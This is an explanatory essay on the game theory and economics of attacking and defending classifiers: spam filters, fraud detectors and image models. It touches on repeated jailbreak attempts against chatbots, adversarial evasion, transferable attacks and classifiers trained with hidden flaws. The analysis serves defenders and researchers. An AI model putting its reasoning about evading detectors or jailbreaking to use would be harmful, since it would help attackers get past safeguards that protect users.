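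In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) argue for assuming that the classifier is public. They say secrecy "is not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rules from the decisions. In their opening example, a school admits children partly on the number of books at home, which predicts success. Parents who learn this can buy books without anyone reading them.

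A school that expects this can raise its requirement. If parents are willing to buy up to 50 extra books, and the school wants families that had 100 to begin with, it can publish a requirement of 150. Families that started with fewer than 100 won't buy enough to reach it, but families with 100 now have to buy 50 more. Spam filters can make less use of this remedy, because people who write legitimate email don't study the filter and adjust their messages to pass it.

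Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers changed their reviews only a little and the assumed costs of those changes were partly wrong. They accept that good performance may sometimes require secrecy.

### Randomising over thresholds

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* allows the defender to use any classifier and finds that the defender needs only simple ones. At equilibrium, the defender ranks possible behaviours by how much an attacker would gain from them, draws a threshold at random, and flags everything above it.

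For example, suppose a quarter of the apps in an app store are malicious. An app can show few, many or very many intrusive advertisements, which earn a malicious developer $20, $50 or $80 before the store acts. Among honest apps, 80% show few, 15% many and 5% very many. Removing a malicious app costs its developer $100 in future income and saves the store $100, while removing an honest app costs the store $100.

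At equilibrium, the store leaves apps with few advertisements alone, removes 30% of those with many, and removes 60% of those with very many. It can do this by setting the threshold at "many" 30% of the time and at "very many" another 30%, and removing nothing the rest of the time. A malicious developer then expects $20 from each option, because 50 − 0.3 × 100 and 80 − 0.6 × 100 both equal 20.

The malicious developers choose few advertisements 40% of the time, many 45% and very many 15%. Among 2,000 apps, 225 malicious and 225 honest ones then have many advertisements, and 75 of each have very many. The store gains as often as it loses by removing one of these apps, so it has no reason to change its removal probabilities. Among apps with few advertisements, 200 are malicious and 1,200 are honest, so the store does best to leave them alone. At the two levels that risk removal, malicious developers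 choose "many" three times as often as "very many", just as honest developers do.

Because of false positives, this game, like spam filtering, is not zero-sum. But the store's loss from them does not depend on what the attackers do, so adding it to the attackers' payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing their incentives. By the minimax theorem, the store then loses nothing by announcing its probabilities in advance, so false positives alone do not make the order of moves matter.

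The model assumes that attackers keep their immediate reward even if the defender catches them. This suits malicious apps and fake news but not spam, since a blocked message earns nothing. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* drops this assumption and lets the defender be unsure which type of attacker it faces. The equilibrium defence still maximises the defender's average payoff against the worst response, as does any Stackelberg defence.

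*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) sets a fixed limit on the false-positive rate instead of penalizing false positives. The attacker sees the classifier, and a blocked attack earns nothing. To keep the attacker's expected earnings at or below V, the defender must detect an attack worth R with probability at least 1 − V/R, or zero if R is below V. The defender lowers V until the false-positive rate reaches the limit.

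With the rewards and honest apps from the app store, a 1% limit on false positives lets the store block only 20% of the apps with very many advertisements, and V is $64. Raising the limit to 5% reduces V to about $41. The attacker earns most of this money because of the limit, since it would earn nothing if the store could block everything.

Petrova and colleagues, several of whom worked at the security company Avast, also tested detectors of data theft. Their attacker sends stolen data out of a network by hiding it in DNS queries, the requests computers send to look up internet addresses. An informed attacker could extract data 50% faster against the best conventional detector than against their own.

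Randomisation also matters for image classifiers. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues studied games in which the attacker makes small changes to images. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) summarise research of this kind in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*. They report that no pair of fixed strategies is an equilibrium, that mixed strategies can make classifiers more robust, and that equilibria exist if both sides can randomise freely enough. Fixed strategies give no equilibrium because, as in the two-tuning game, every fixed choice gives the other side a reason to switch.

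Gao and colleagues object that in practice people deploy one neural network with a fixed structure, and that the simultaneous game has no equilibrium for such networks. They prove that the sequential game has one when the classifier moves first. For a particular measure of the attacker's success, the resulting network has the highest accuracy under attack of any single network with that structure. A mixture of networks might still do better, just as the 30–70 mixture catches 55% of spam when the best single tuning catches 40%.

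### Does secrecy help the defender?

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026, first released in November 2025), Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum tried to measure the value of secrecy. They ran nine attacks against 181 image classifiers, so their results apply to detectors only by analogy. The attacker cannot query the target, so they prepare altered images on a substitute model. The defender chooses between an ordinary model and a "defended" one, which is harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered images. The attacker chooses which of the two kinds to use as the substitute.

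Attackers did better when their substitute model was the same kind as the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, ordinary models misclassified 77% of images on average when the attacker used an ordinary substitute, and between 21% and 28% when the attacker used a defended one. Defended models misclassified 15% when the substitute was ordinary and between 19% and 21% when it was defended. The attacker therefore has a reason to find out which kind of model the defender uses.

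Fenaux and colleagues then treated the measured error rates as payoffs. For one of the strongest attacks on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the error rates were these:

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended substitute | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If both sides choose at once, the defender should use the ordinary model 21.5% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%. If the defender has to announce its choice, it uses the defended model, the attacker uses a defended substitute, and the error rate rises by 0.34 percentage points to 36.41%. Across nine attacks and two image datasets, announcing the choice raised the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the increase was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

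Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. The effect they find is very small, at 0.34 points, and it comes from randomising rather than from keeping the policy secret. In their sequential game, the defender can announce only a fixed choice, not a mixture. By the minimax theorem, a defender who announced that they would use the ordinary model 21.5% of the time, but kept each draw secret, would do as well as one who announced nothing.

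The defender can do better with an undefended model when the attacker uses a defended substitute. The undefended ImageNet models got 24.2% of unaltered images wrong, against 28.3% for the defended ones. The attack adds 10.6 points to the undefended models' error rate and only 8.1 to the defended models', but the undefended models still have the lower total. Their advantage comes from their higher accuracy on unaltered images, not from surprising the attacker.

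These results do not show that secrecy is useless in general, because the attacker learned only whether the target was defended, not its parameters, and could not try variants on it. An attacker who can learn the parameters or try variants has far more to gain.

### Missing attacks and imperfect players

The value of a game depends on which attacks the analyst has listed, and the minimax guarantee covers only those attacks. Suppose there is also an attack C, and the filter catches 30% of it when tuned against A and 10% when tuned against B. The 30–70 mixture, which guarantees 55% against A and B, catches only 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16% of C. If the provider learns about C, its best response is to tune against A six-sevenths of the time, which guarantees about 27% against all three attacks.

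Earlier tests of such attacks had used only ordinary substitutes. With that restriction, the best of the nine attacks gave defended CIFAR-10 image models an error rate of 16.9%. When Fenaux and colleagues also allowed defended substitutes, the rate rose to 29.5%. An equilibrium calculated from the earlier tests would have made the defended models look much safer than they were.

The payoffs can be as hard to know as the attacks. Brückner and colleagues could not estimate from recent mail how much changing their messages reduced senders' payoffs, so they had to choose a value that worked reasonably well. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a simultaneous model requires the attacker to know more in one respect. An attacker who cannot observe the defender's strategy has to predict it, which requires knowing what the defender wants, whereas one who can observe it only has to respond.

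Real players may also not play equilibrium strategies, as Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) note in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*. This matters less in their model, where the defender looks only at how often each symbol occurs in a long sequence. Most practical detectors are more complex, but in this special case one attack is nearly optimal whatever the defender does, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the defender's strategy.

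In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the attacker does. The 30–70 mixture catches 55% of spam whether the spammer sends A or B, so it catches no more when the spammer makes a mistake. If the spammer never adapts and keeps sending 80% A, the provider catches 21 points less than the 76% it would catch by tuning against A.

Tuning against A catches 76% of spam if the spammer doesn't adapt and 20% if it does. This beats the mixture on average only if the chance that the spammer adapts is below 37.5%. The provider can't work out that chance from the catch rates, because it depends on how much the spammer gains from a delivered message and how much it costs to switch attacks.

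## Models of unequal motivation

The two-tuning game leaves out what a delivered message is worth to the spammer and what it costs to switch attacks. In economic models called contests, each side decides how much to spend on winning.

### Effort and the chance of winning

*The theory of contests*, a survey, describes a contest by its prize, the cost of effort, and a rule that turns both sides' efforts into their chances of winning. Under the best-known rule, which the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, each side's chance equals its share of the total effort. If an attacker spends $300 and a defender $100, the attacker wins 75% of the time. The 75% can instead represent a share of the prize, such as the share of a spam campaign that reaches the inbox.

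Write Va and Vd for the values that attacker and defender place on winning, and x and y for what they spend. The attacker's expected profit is

Va × x/(x + y) − x.

The attacker does best to raise x until one more dollar would add exactly a dollar to the expected winnings, which means

Va × y/(x + y)² = 1.

The defender's condition is the same with the roles exchanged: Vd × x/(x + y)² = 1. Together they give x/y = Va/Vd, so each side spends in proportion to how much it values winning, and the attacker wins with probability

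Va/(Va + Vd).

If winning is worth $1,000 to each side, each spends $250 and wins half the time. If it is worth $3,000 to the attacker and $1,000 to the defender, the attacker spends $562.50, the defender spends $187.50, and the attacker wins 75% of the time. The defender spends less than when the stakes were equal because each dollar now improves its chances less.

Cheaper effort has the same effect on the result as stronger motivation. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives each side its own price per unit of effort, and the chance of winning then depends on each side's value for winning divided by its price. An attacker who values winning no more than the defender but pays a third as much for effort also wins 75% of the time. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) note the same equivalence in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*. An evaluator therefore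 can't tell from a win rate whether attackers value winning more or pay less for effort, but can tell from total spending, because in this model the two sides' spending stays in proportion to their values whatever the prices.

The model also sets no limit on what either side can spend. If the more motivated attacker has only $100, the defender's best response is to spend $216, and the attacker wins 32% of the time instead of 75%.

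Chance plays a large part in Tullock's rule, and reducing it favours the more motivated side. In a general version of the rule, each side's effort counts as x^r instead of x. With r = 0.5, the attacker who values winning three times as much wins 63% of the time, compared with 75% at r = 1. In the limit as r grows, the side that spends more always wins, both sides randomise their spending, and the same attacker wins 83% of the time. The result therefore depends on r as well as on the two values, and r would have to be estimated from data on the detector.

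The order of moves matters here too. Suppose winning is worth $3,000 to the defender and $1,000 to the attacker. If they choose at the same time, the defender wins 75% of the time. If the defender first spends $1,000 where the attacker can see it, the attacker would expect to lose money at any level of spending, so it stays away. A defender who valued winning less than the attacker did would spend less when moving first than when moving simultaneously, and would lose more often.

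### When an attack pays

Some people who could attack a detector never do. Let V be the gain from a successful attempt, L the loss if the detector catches it, c the cost of each attempt and d the detection rate. An attempt pays when

(1 − d)V − dL > c.

The attacker stays away once the detection rate d reaches (V − c)/(V + L). If the gain V is $100 and the cost c is $1, the defender needs a detection rate of 99% when a caught attacker loses nothing more (L = 0). If a caught attacker also loses $100, perhaps because the provider freezes an account balance, the defender needs only 49.5%.

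Attackers also pay some costs only once, such as the cost of writing a tool. With the same gain and cost, no further loss and 98% detection, each attempt earns $1 on average, so a $2,000 tool pays only if the attacker can use it more than 2,000 times. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this kind to explain why criminals rarely attack software with few users. A program with 10,000 users costs less to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams) predicted from such fixed costs that mass attackers would mostly exploit one flaw per software version, prefer easy flaws and be slow to take up new ones. Data on two million attack signatures confirmed this. Both papers concern software flaws, but a disguise that gets past a large provider's filter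 likewise recovers its development cost sooner than one that gets past a small provider's.

Cheaper AI models lower these costs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A language model found over 600, while a conventional tool found slightly more than 300. The language model cost roughly $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. They estimated that the language model was worth using only if a password was worth more than 40 cents, a threshold that falls as models get cheaper.

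In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the attacker gives up if the defender is more motivated, meaning that the defender's cost of effort is lower relative to what it stands to gain. The defender then does just enough to keep the attacker away. If the attacker is more motivated, the defender has to make as much effort as it can. The chance of a break-in in this model depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, not on their shares of the total. Varian only sketches the argument, and it has a gap. He assumes that each extra unit of net defence helps less than the one before, which implies that each extra unit of attack does more damage than the one before. An attacker who gains nothing from a small effort might therefore still gain from a large one.

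### The price of repeated attempts

By the earlier formula, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against 99% detection has a 63% chance of at least one success. If attempts are free, even a slightly interested attacker can keep trying until one works. Motivation matters when attempts cost money. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt uses up a $1 account. The attacker needs 1/(1 − d) = 100 attempts per success on average, so a success costs an average of $100, and only an attacker who values it at more than that has reason to try.

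This cost rises steeply near perfect detection. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 51% increases the cost of a success from $2.00 to $2.04, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it from $50 to $100, and going from 99% to 99.9% increases it to $1,000. An improvement that looks negligible in a table of detection rates can therefore make an attack too expensive for most attackers.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on repeated attempts to jailbreak several chatbots with 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance of success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all requests usually rose much more slowly, because a few requests were extremely unlikely to succeed on any one attempt.

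Suppose half of an attacker's goals succeed on 2% of tries and the other half never do. The average is still 1% per try, the same as before, but the average success rate per goal is 43% after 100 tries, not 63%, and it never passes 50%. An evaluator who extrapolated from the average would greatly overestimate the success of persistent attackers. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend extrapolating from an estimate of how single-try success rates vary between goals. On artificial data, this cut the error in the estimated growth rate about tenfold.

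The defender can also make attempts depend on each other. If the gang buys 100 accounts at once for $100, and the provider recognises the batch and closes it after ten failures, the gang has a 9.6% chance of a success, so a success costs over $1,000. Dependence can also help the attacker, because a wording that gets past the filter once will probably do so again. If the gang can send 1,000 copies from the same account before the provider retrains the filter, each delivered message costs about ten cents. The cost of a success can therefore differ by a factor of 10,000 at the same 99% detection rate.

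### Holding every point

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer considered an island surrounded by dikes, where the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. He called this a weakest-link problem. Varian applied the idea to computer systems that several people maintain. If security depends on the weakest part, the person with the least to gain relative to the cost of effort determines how secure the system is. If it depends on everyone's total effort, the person with the most to gain does all the work and the others rely on them. When a company has separate teams for its email, upload and chat detectors, the least motivated team may determine how safe the company is.

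The sea does not look for the lowest dike, but an attacker does. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a defender who must hold every point against an attacker who needs only one, with a Tullock contest at each. For a detector, the points might be different disguises that it has to recognise. With n points, and as long as Vd is at least (n − 1)Va, the attacker wins with probability

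1 − (Vd/(Va + Vd))^n.

If an attacker values winning at 40 and a defender values it at 200, the attacker would win 17% of the time at a single point. With four points, the attacker wins 52% of the time, although the defender still spends five times as much. When Vd falls below (n − 1)Va, the defender's expected profit is zero, and it sometimes surrenders without spending anything. Clark and Konrad found that with enough points this happens even to a defender with an advantage at every point.

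Kovenock and colleagues tested the case of four points on 96 students at Purdue University, who played for money. They used Tullock's rule and also a rule under which the higher spender at each point always wins it. The defender's prize was 200 tokens throughout. The predictions here follow from the two models' equilibrium strategies:

| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker wins, predicted | Attacker wins, observed |
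|---|---|---|
| Tullock's rule, 40 | 52% | 51% |
| Tullock's rule, 80 | 74% | 68% |
| Higher spender wins, 40 | 40% | 33% |
| Higher spender wins, 80 | 69% | 68% |

The models predicted win rates better than they predicted how players would use their effort. Under Tullock's rule, the students put in 21% to 47% more effort than the model predicts. Win rates under that rule depend only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, so they may have stayed close to the predictions because both sides put in too much. The model also predicts that attackers will spread their effort over all four points, but more than half the time they attacked one or none.

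In a different model, each side has a fixed budget and nothing else to spend it on, so motivation plays no role. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) explains that a defender who must hold n points does as well as it would holding one point if the attacker's budget were n times as large. With ten points, a defender with ten times the attacker's budget wins half the time, and one with 100 times the attacker's budget wins 95% of the time.

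*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that the weakest-link model exaggerates the danger from mass attackers. It explains that most internet users come to no harm each year, even if each has some weak point, because an attack on millions of people has to make money on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. The weakest-link model therefore fits an intruder who has chosen one company better than it fits a spammer who doesn't care who receives the message.

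### Passing several checks

Weakest-link models usually put the defender at a disadvantage. Chowdhury et al. (2016), for example, treat terrorism this way, because the intelligence agencies lose if any attack succeeds. But in many attacks on detectors, the attacker has to get through several steps and the defender needs to catch only one. A fraudster may have to open an account, link a bank card and make a transfer, with a detector at each step. If each detector independently catches 70% of attempts, 2.7% get past all three.

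Several checks can offset a large difference in motivation. The weakest-link formula applies here with the roles exchanged, so an attacker who values winning three times as much as the defender wins 75% of the time against one check, 56% against two, 42% against three and 32% against four.

Independence matters even more here than for repeated attempts. If the three detectors learned from the same data and miss the same frauds, the fraudster gets through 30% of the time, as if there were only one detector. The attacker may also be able to choose between routes. If hijacking an old account requires passing only one of the checks, the fraudster will do that, and the other two add no protection. Paarporn and Marden describe networks that combine the two structures this way, and the solution for the simple weakest-link case is a building block for them.

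### When a defence pays for itself

Samsinger and colleagues (2021) model both sides' costs in one game. The defender chooses between an ordinary image classifier and a defended one, as in Fenaux and colleagues' experiments. The attacker chooses whether to attack and can alter at most a certain share of the images. Each side has a start-up cost, a running cost, a reward for success and a penalty for failure.

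The attacker attacks when the success rate exceeds (c + L)/(V + L), which restates the condition already given. Samsinger and colleagues expect this threshold to be close to zero in practice, because attacks cost little and usually go unpunished, so the attacker always attacks. That conclusion is plausible for image classifiers, where even defended models often fail, but less safe for a detector that stops 99% of attempts, because a $1 account and a $100 gain put the threshold at 1% even without a penalty.

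For the defender, the game uses the correct classification rate, the share of all inputs that the model gets right. If a model is right on a share a of unaltered inputs and a share b of adversarial ones, and adversarial inputs make up a share s of the total, the rate is

(1 − s)a + sb.

Suppose the defended model loses Δa on unaltered inputs and gains Δb on adversarial ones. If the two models cost the same to run, the defence pays only when

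s > Δa/(Δa + Δb).

For example, if the ordinary model correctly classifies 95% of unaltered images and no adversarial ones, and the defended model correctly classifies 86% of unaltered images and 44% of adversarial ones, the defended model is more accurate overall when the share of adversarial images exceeds a threshold of 9/(9 + 44), or about 17%. Samsinger and colleagues found a threshold of about 17% for their main example, using published accuracy figures for real defences. For another set of defences, the ordinary model was best when less than about 10% of images were adversarial, a mild defence was best between 10% and 30%, and a stronger one was best above 30%.

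Raff and colleagues' break-even formula took the share of attacks as given, but here the attacker chooses it. If the attacker's threshold lies between its success rates against the two models, both sides randomise at equilibrium, and the share of adversarial inputs leaves the defender indifferent between the models. In the example, that share is 17%. A larger reward for the attacker would make the defender use the defended model more often but leave the share unchanged. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that this equilibrium matters in practice, because a small change by either side disrupts it.

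The 17% threshold depends on a missed attack harming the defender no more than a misjudged ordinary image. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm, the threshold drops to 9/(9 + 440), or 2%. An evaluator who applies the result to fraud, where attacks are rare but expensive, needs to know the relative harm of the two errors at least as much as the accuracy figures.

### Values that nobody knows exactly

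In all these models, each side knows what winning is worth to the other. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, point out that the same asset can be worth very different amounts to the two sides. A patent that cost its owner $1 million to develop may be worth far more to a competitor that already has factories and customers. A defender who judged the attacker's motivation by its own losses would then underestimate it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues add that some attackers act from curiosity or ideology, or for a government, which makes it hard to put a dollar value on winning. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues treat that value as practically unlimited for an attacker with a mission. Raising such an attacker's costs won't deter it, but may give the defender more time.

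An attacker's motivation also depends on the value they expect to gain. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues study decoy computers, which lower that value by making intruders doubt that what they have found is real. Someone who gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot but cannot check them has a similar problem.

Mistakes about values have a fairly small effect on the outcome of Tullock's contest. If the defender believes that winning is worth $1,000 to the attacker when it is really worth $3,000, the defender spends $250 instead of $187.50. An attacker who anticipates this spends $616 and wins 71% of the time, compared with 75% when the defender's belief is correct. The decision whether to attack at all is more sensitive to such mistakes, because a small error near the threshold reverses it.

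The attacker may not know the detection rate either. Suppose a success is worth $300, each attempt costs $1, and the attacker thinks the detector is equally likely to catch 99% of attempts or all of them. Each failure makes a perfect detector seem more likely, and after 69 failures the expected value of another attempt is less than $1. If the detector actually catches 99% of attempts, half of such attackers will give up before their first success, even though they would profit on average by continuing, since a success costs an average of $100.

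## Theorems on unequal computing power

The contest models assume a rule that turns each side's spending into a chance of winning. Complexity theorists instead try to prove that one side's task needs more computation than the other's. Their theorems cover simplified attackers and defenders, and most rest on unproved assumptions.

### Measuring how hard a problem is

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. Evading a filter is such a problem, because a spammer can check a message with a single run of the filter, even if finding one that gets through is hard. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem.

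The class Sigma-2-P also contains problems of the form "is there a choice that no reply can defeat?" A provider who wants a robust filter asks whether some setting of the filter withstands every disguise. Even to confirm that a promising setting works, the provider has to show that no disguise defeats it. Complexity theorists conjecture that the hardest problems in Sigma-2-P would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

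Suppose a filter has 10 on-off settings and reads 20 yes-or-no features of each message. A spammer who tries every possible message against one combination of settings runs the filter 2^20 times, or about a million. A provider who tries every combination against every message runs it 1,024 times as often, or about 1.07 billion times. Clever methods avoid much of this work, and the two classes describe how much they can avoid in the worst case.

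These classes are coarse because they don't distinguish a running time that grows with the square of the input's length from one that grows with its tenth power. Circuit size is a finer measure. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates (AND, OR and NOT), and its size is the number of gates, which roughly matches the number of elementary steps in the computation.

### Attacking a classifier and making one robust

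Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the attacker's and defender's problems for ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network built from sums, multiplication by constants, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved that it is NP-hard for an attacker to determine whether some change to a given input, within a set limit, alters the network's answer. They also proved that it is Sigma-2-P-hard for a defender to determine whether some allowed choice of the network's parameters keeps the answer the same for every change within the limit, even when protecting only one input.

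Both proofs use the fact that a ReLU network can imitate a logical formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)", outputting 1 exactly when the formula is true. Finding values that make such a formula true is a well-known NP-hard problem, and an attacker who could always find an input that changes the network's output from 0 to 1 could solve it. For the defender's problem, Marro and Lombardi turn some of the formula's variables into parameters of the network. Choosing robust parameters then means choosing values for those variables that keep the formula false whatever values the others take.

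The ordering reverses if the defender checks each input at run time. Marro and Lombardi's example is a defence called Counter-Attack, which attacks each incoming input and flags it if the attack succeeds. Suppose the defence searches for changes of up to 5 units, and a spammer moves a message 5 units, from a point that the network classifies as spam to one that it classifies as legitimate. The search around the new message finds the original, which the network classifies as spam, so the defence flags the new message. It catches every attack of 5 units or less in the same way.

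A spammer who can move the message 8 units may still succeed, but must find a point where the network is wrong and gives the same wrong answer everywhere within 5 units. The condition on nearby points adds a second layer to the attacker's problem, which Marro and Lombardi proved is Sigma-2-P-hard, while running the defence is only NP-hard.

This reversal is of limited use to a mail provider, which would have to solve an NP-hard problem for every message, while the spammer solves a harder problem only for the messages it wants to disguise. Counter-Attack also flags any legitimate message close to the network's decision boundary, so with a fragile network it might flag nearly everything. Marro and Lombardi offer it as a proof of concept and recommend combining run-time checks with robust training. They also expect evasion to be easy in practice if the attacker can change an input by much more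 than the defence's search covers.

### Why hard problems can be easy in practice

An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst case. Marro and Lombardi chose networks that encode difficult formulas and did not examine whether training would produce such networks. Against the networks people use, attackers may do well with heuristics, fast methods that usually work but aren't guaranteed to.

Marro and Lombardi tested this on small image classifiers with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For about 2,200 images from each of two collections, they used an exact solver to find the smallest change that altered the classifier's answer, and compared it with the best result from seven heuristic attacks. The best heuristic change was on average only 2% to 5% larger. The full experiment took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, but the heuristics did about as well with faster settings that took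 around eight hours on one desktop computer. The comparison leaves out the 12% to 16% of cases where the solver could not establish the smallest change, and these may have been harder for the heuristics too.

The proof that attacking is NP-hard therefore gives a defender little assurance. The defender's problem may also be easier in practice than in theory, but the experiment did not measure how close robust training comes to the best achievable robustness. Marro and Lombardi argue by analogy that defending is harder than attacking in practice too. Two-layer logical formulas are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary ones, and researchers keep breaking new defences with small changes to old attacks. Their theorem is a plausible explanation for these repeated breaks, but so is the lower standard of proof for attack papers that Zhang described.

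### The T-squared rule

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) directly compare the two sides' budgets in a game between two players, Alice and Bob, who each have a limit on circuit size. Both can draw labelled examples of ordinary inputs, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate. They prove that every classification task learnable within the smaller of two budgets allows at least one of three things.

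The first is a watermark. Alice trains a classifier with a hidden flaw and gives it to Bob along with some test inputs. Bob has less computing power than Alice, so he can't tell the test inputs from ordinary ones and gets too many of them wrong. Someone with Alice's computing power who had trained a separate classifier would get them right, so Bob's mistakes show that he is using Alice's classifier.

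The second is an adversarial defence. Bob trains a classifier and shows it to Alice, who sends him a batch of inputs. Either the classifier must get most of them right, or Bob must recognise that the batch is not ordinary. He must also let ordinary batches through.

The third is a transferable attack, in which Alice sends a batch of inputs without seeing any classifier, and every Bob within the size limit misclassifies too many of them and can't tell the batch from an ordinary one.

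If we write S for the larger budget and ignore logarithms, the theorem uses these circuit sizes:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | about S | below √S |
| Adversarial defence | below √S | about S |
| Transferable attack | about S | about S |

The square root arises because randomising takes extra gates. Głuch and colleagues set up a zero-sum game in which each player chooses a circuit with up to s gates. The game is finite, so by the minimax theorem it has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. There are far too many circuits to mix over all of them, but Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that choosing at random from a short list works almost as well. Here the list needs roughly s circuits of s gates each, or about s² gates in total. A defender facing attackers with 1,000 gates would therefore need about a million.

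Głuch and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb. If the attacker has a budget of T, a defender's budget of order T² is enough to build a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions. A defender who spends that much and still fails has evidence that the task allows a transferable attack. Suppose that $1,000 of computing is enough to withstand an attacker who spends $10. By the rule, $100,000 would be enough against an attacker who spends $100, and $10 million against one who spends $1,000. These budgets are sufficient, but a cheaper defence may exist.

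The hidden constants are large. At the error tolerance used in the proof, Lipton and Young's bound gives a list of nearly 8 million circuits against 1,000-gate attackers, or about 8 billion gates instead of a million. The guarantee is also weak, because the theorem ensures only that Bob lets an ordinary batch through with probability 13/24, and it allows an attack to succeed unnoticed with probability 11/24. A mail provider couldn't use a defence that raised a false alarm on up to 46% of ordinary batches.

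The T² budget also arguably overstates the work Bob must do on each batch, because a circuit's size includes every gate, whether or not a given input needs it. On an ordinary computer, Bob could store the whole list and run only one randomly drawn circuit, so much of the T² would be storage. Finding the list is a larger problem. Głuch and colleagues prove that it exists but acknowledge that computing the equilibrium looks difficult, and they suggest approximating it with methods that other researchers have developed for large games.

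### Tasks where the budget hardly matters

Głuch and colleagues prove that a defence works even against an attacker with unlimited computing power when the task has a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A filter that compares a single score with a cutoff has a VC dimension of 1. Depending on the cutoff, it can call any one message spam or legitimate, but it can't call the lower-scoring of two messages spam and the higher-scoring one legitimate.

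The cutoff filter shows why computing power may not help the attacker. Suppose Bob's training examples narrow the correct cutoff to between 0.62 and 0.63, and 0.1% of ordinary mail scores in that gap. His filter can be wrong only about messages in the gap. If Alice sends a batch of them, Bob will notice that far more than 0.1% of the batch falls there. In general, the size of Bob's circuit grows only polynomially with the VC dimension and with the accuracy he wants. Guarantees of this kind are of little practical use for large neural networks because their VC dimensions are so high.

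At the other extreme, Głuch and colleagues construct a task where the attacker wins with fewer resources than the defender. The inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre separates the two classes. Half the inputs are encrypted with a scheme that lets people compute on data without decrypting it. The attacker estimates where the line is and sends an encrypted point close to it. The defender can apply a classifier to the point but can't tell that it is close to the line.

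Alice can win in the theorem with far less data than Bob, even if few of her inputs fool him. She needs on the order of 10,000 examples to learn the line to within an error of 0.01%. If Bob learns from 5 million examples, he gets about one in 10 million ordinary inputs wrong, but about one in 2,000 of Alice's. His error rate is 5,000 times higher under attack, which counts as a win for Alice, yet he still handles 99.95% of her inputs correctly. That would be of little use to a spammer, but it might be enough for an attacker who needs only one input to get through.

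Głuch and colleagues also prove that any task with a transferable attack must contain a form of cryptographic hardness. This suggests that such attacks exist only for complex tasks, but a mail provider can't tell from the theorem whether spam filtering is complex enough.

### Whether more computing power makes attacks transferable

An attacker who can break each detector separately can't necessarily break all of them with one attack. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) prove that for classification, a large enough advantage in computing power makes this possible. If the stronger side's budget is roughly the square of the weaker side's, every learnable task has either a transferable attack or a defence, and the watermark is no longer needed as a third possibility.

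Their guarantees are better than those of the earlier theorem but still modest. With one choice of constants, there is either an attack or a defence with a guarantee against every weaker opponent. The attack makes every weaker defender wrong on at least 10% of inputs while changing how often the defender raises a flag by at most one percentage point. The defence ensures that every weaker attacker either causes errors on at most 25% of inputs or shifts the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. An operator would need a very large number of inputs to notice such a small shift.

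The result depends on each input having one correct answer. When Bob's classifier and his second opinion disagree about whether a message is spam, one of them must be wrong, so he can treat disagreement as a warning. If he asks two chatbots for a poem, their answers can differ and both be correct, so a difference doesn't signal an error. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct a task with many valid answers that has neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence when the advantage is slightly less than quadratic.

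In that task, inputs have levels, and a valid answer to an input at level L must continue a long computation to at least level L + √L. Nobody can take a shortcut through the computation. Suppose Bob's training budget covers a million steps. Alice feeds his model's answers back to it as new inputs, and after about 2,000 rounds she reaches a level near a million, where the model can no longer answer. She then encrypts that input so that Bob can't see its level. A fixed model fails on it, but a defender who can compute after seeing the input needs only about 1,000 more steps to answer correctly. (These figures ignore constants.)

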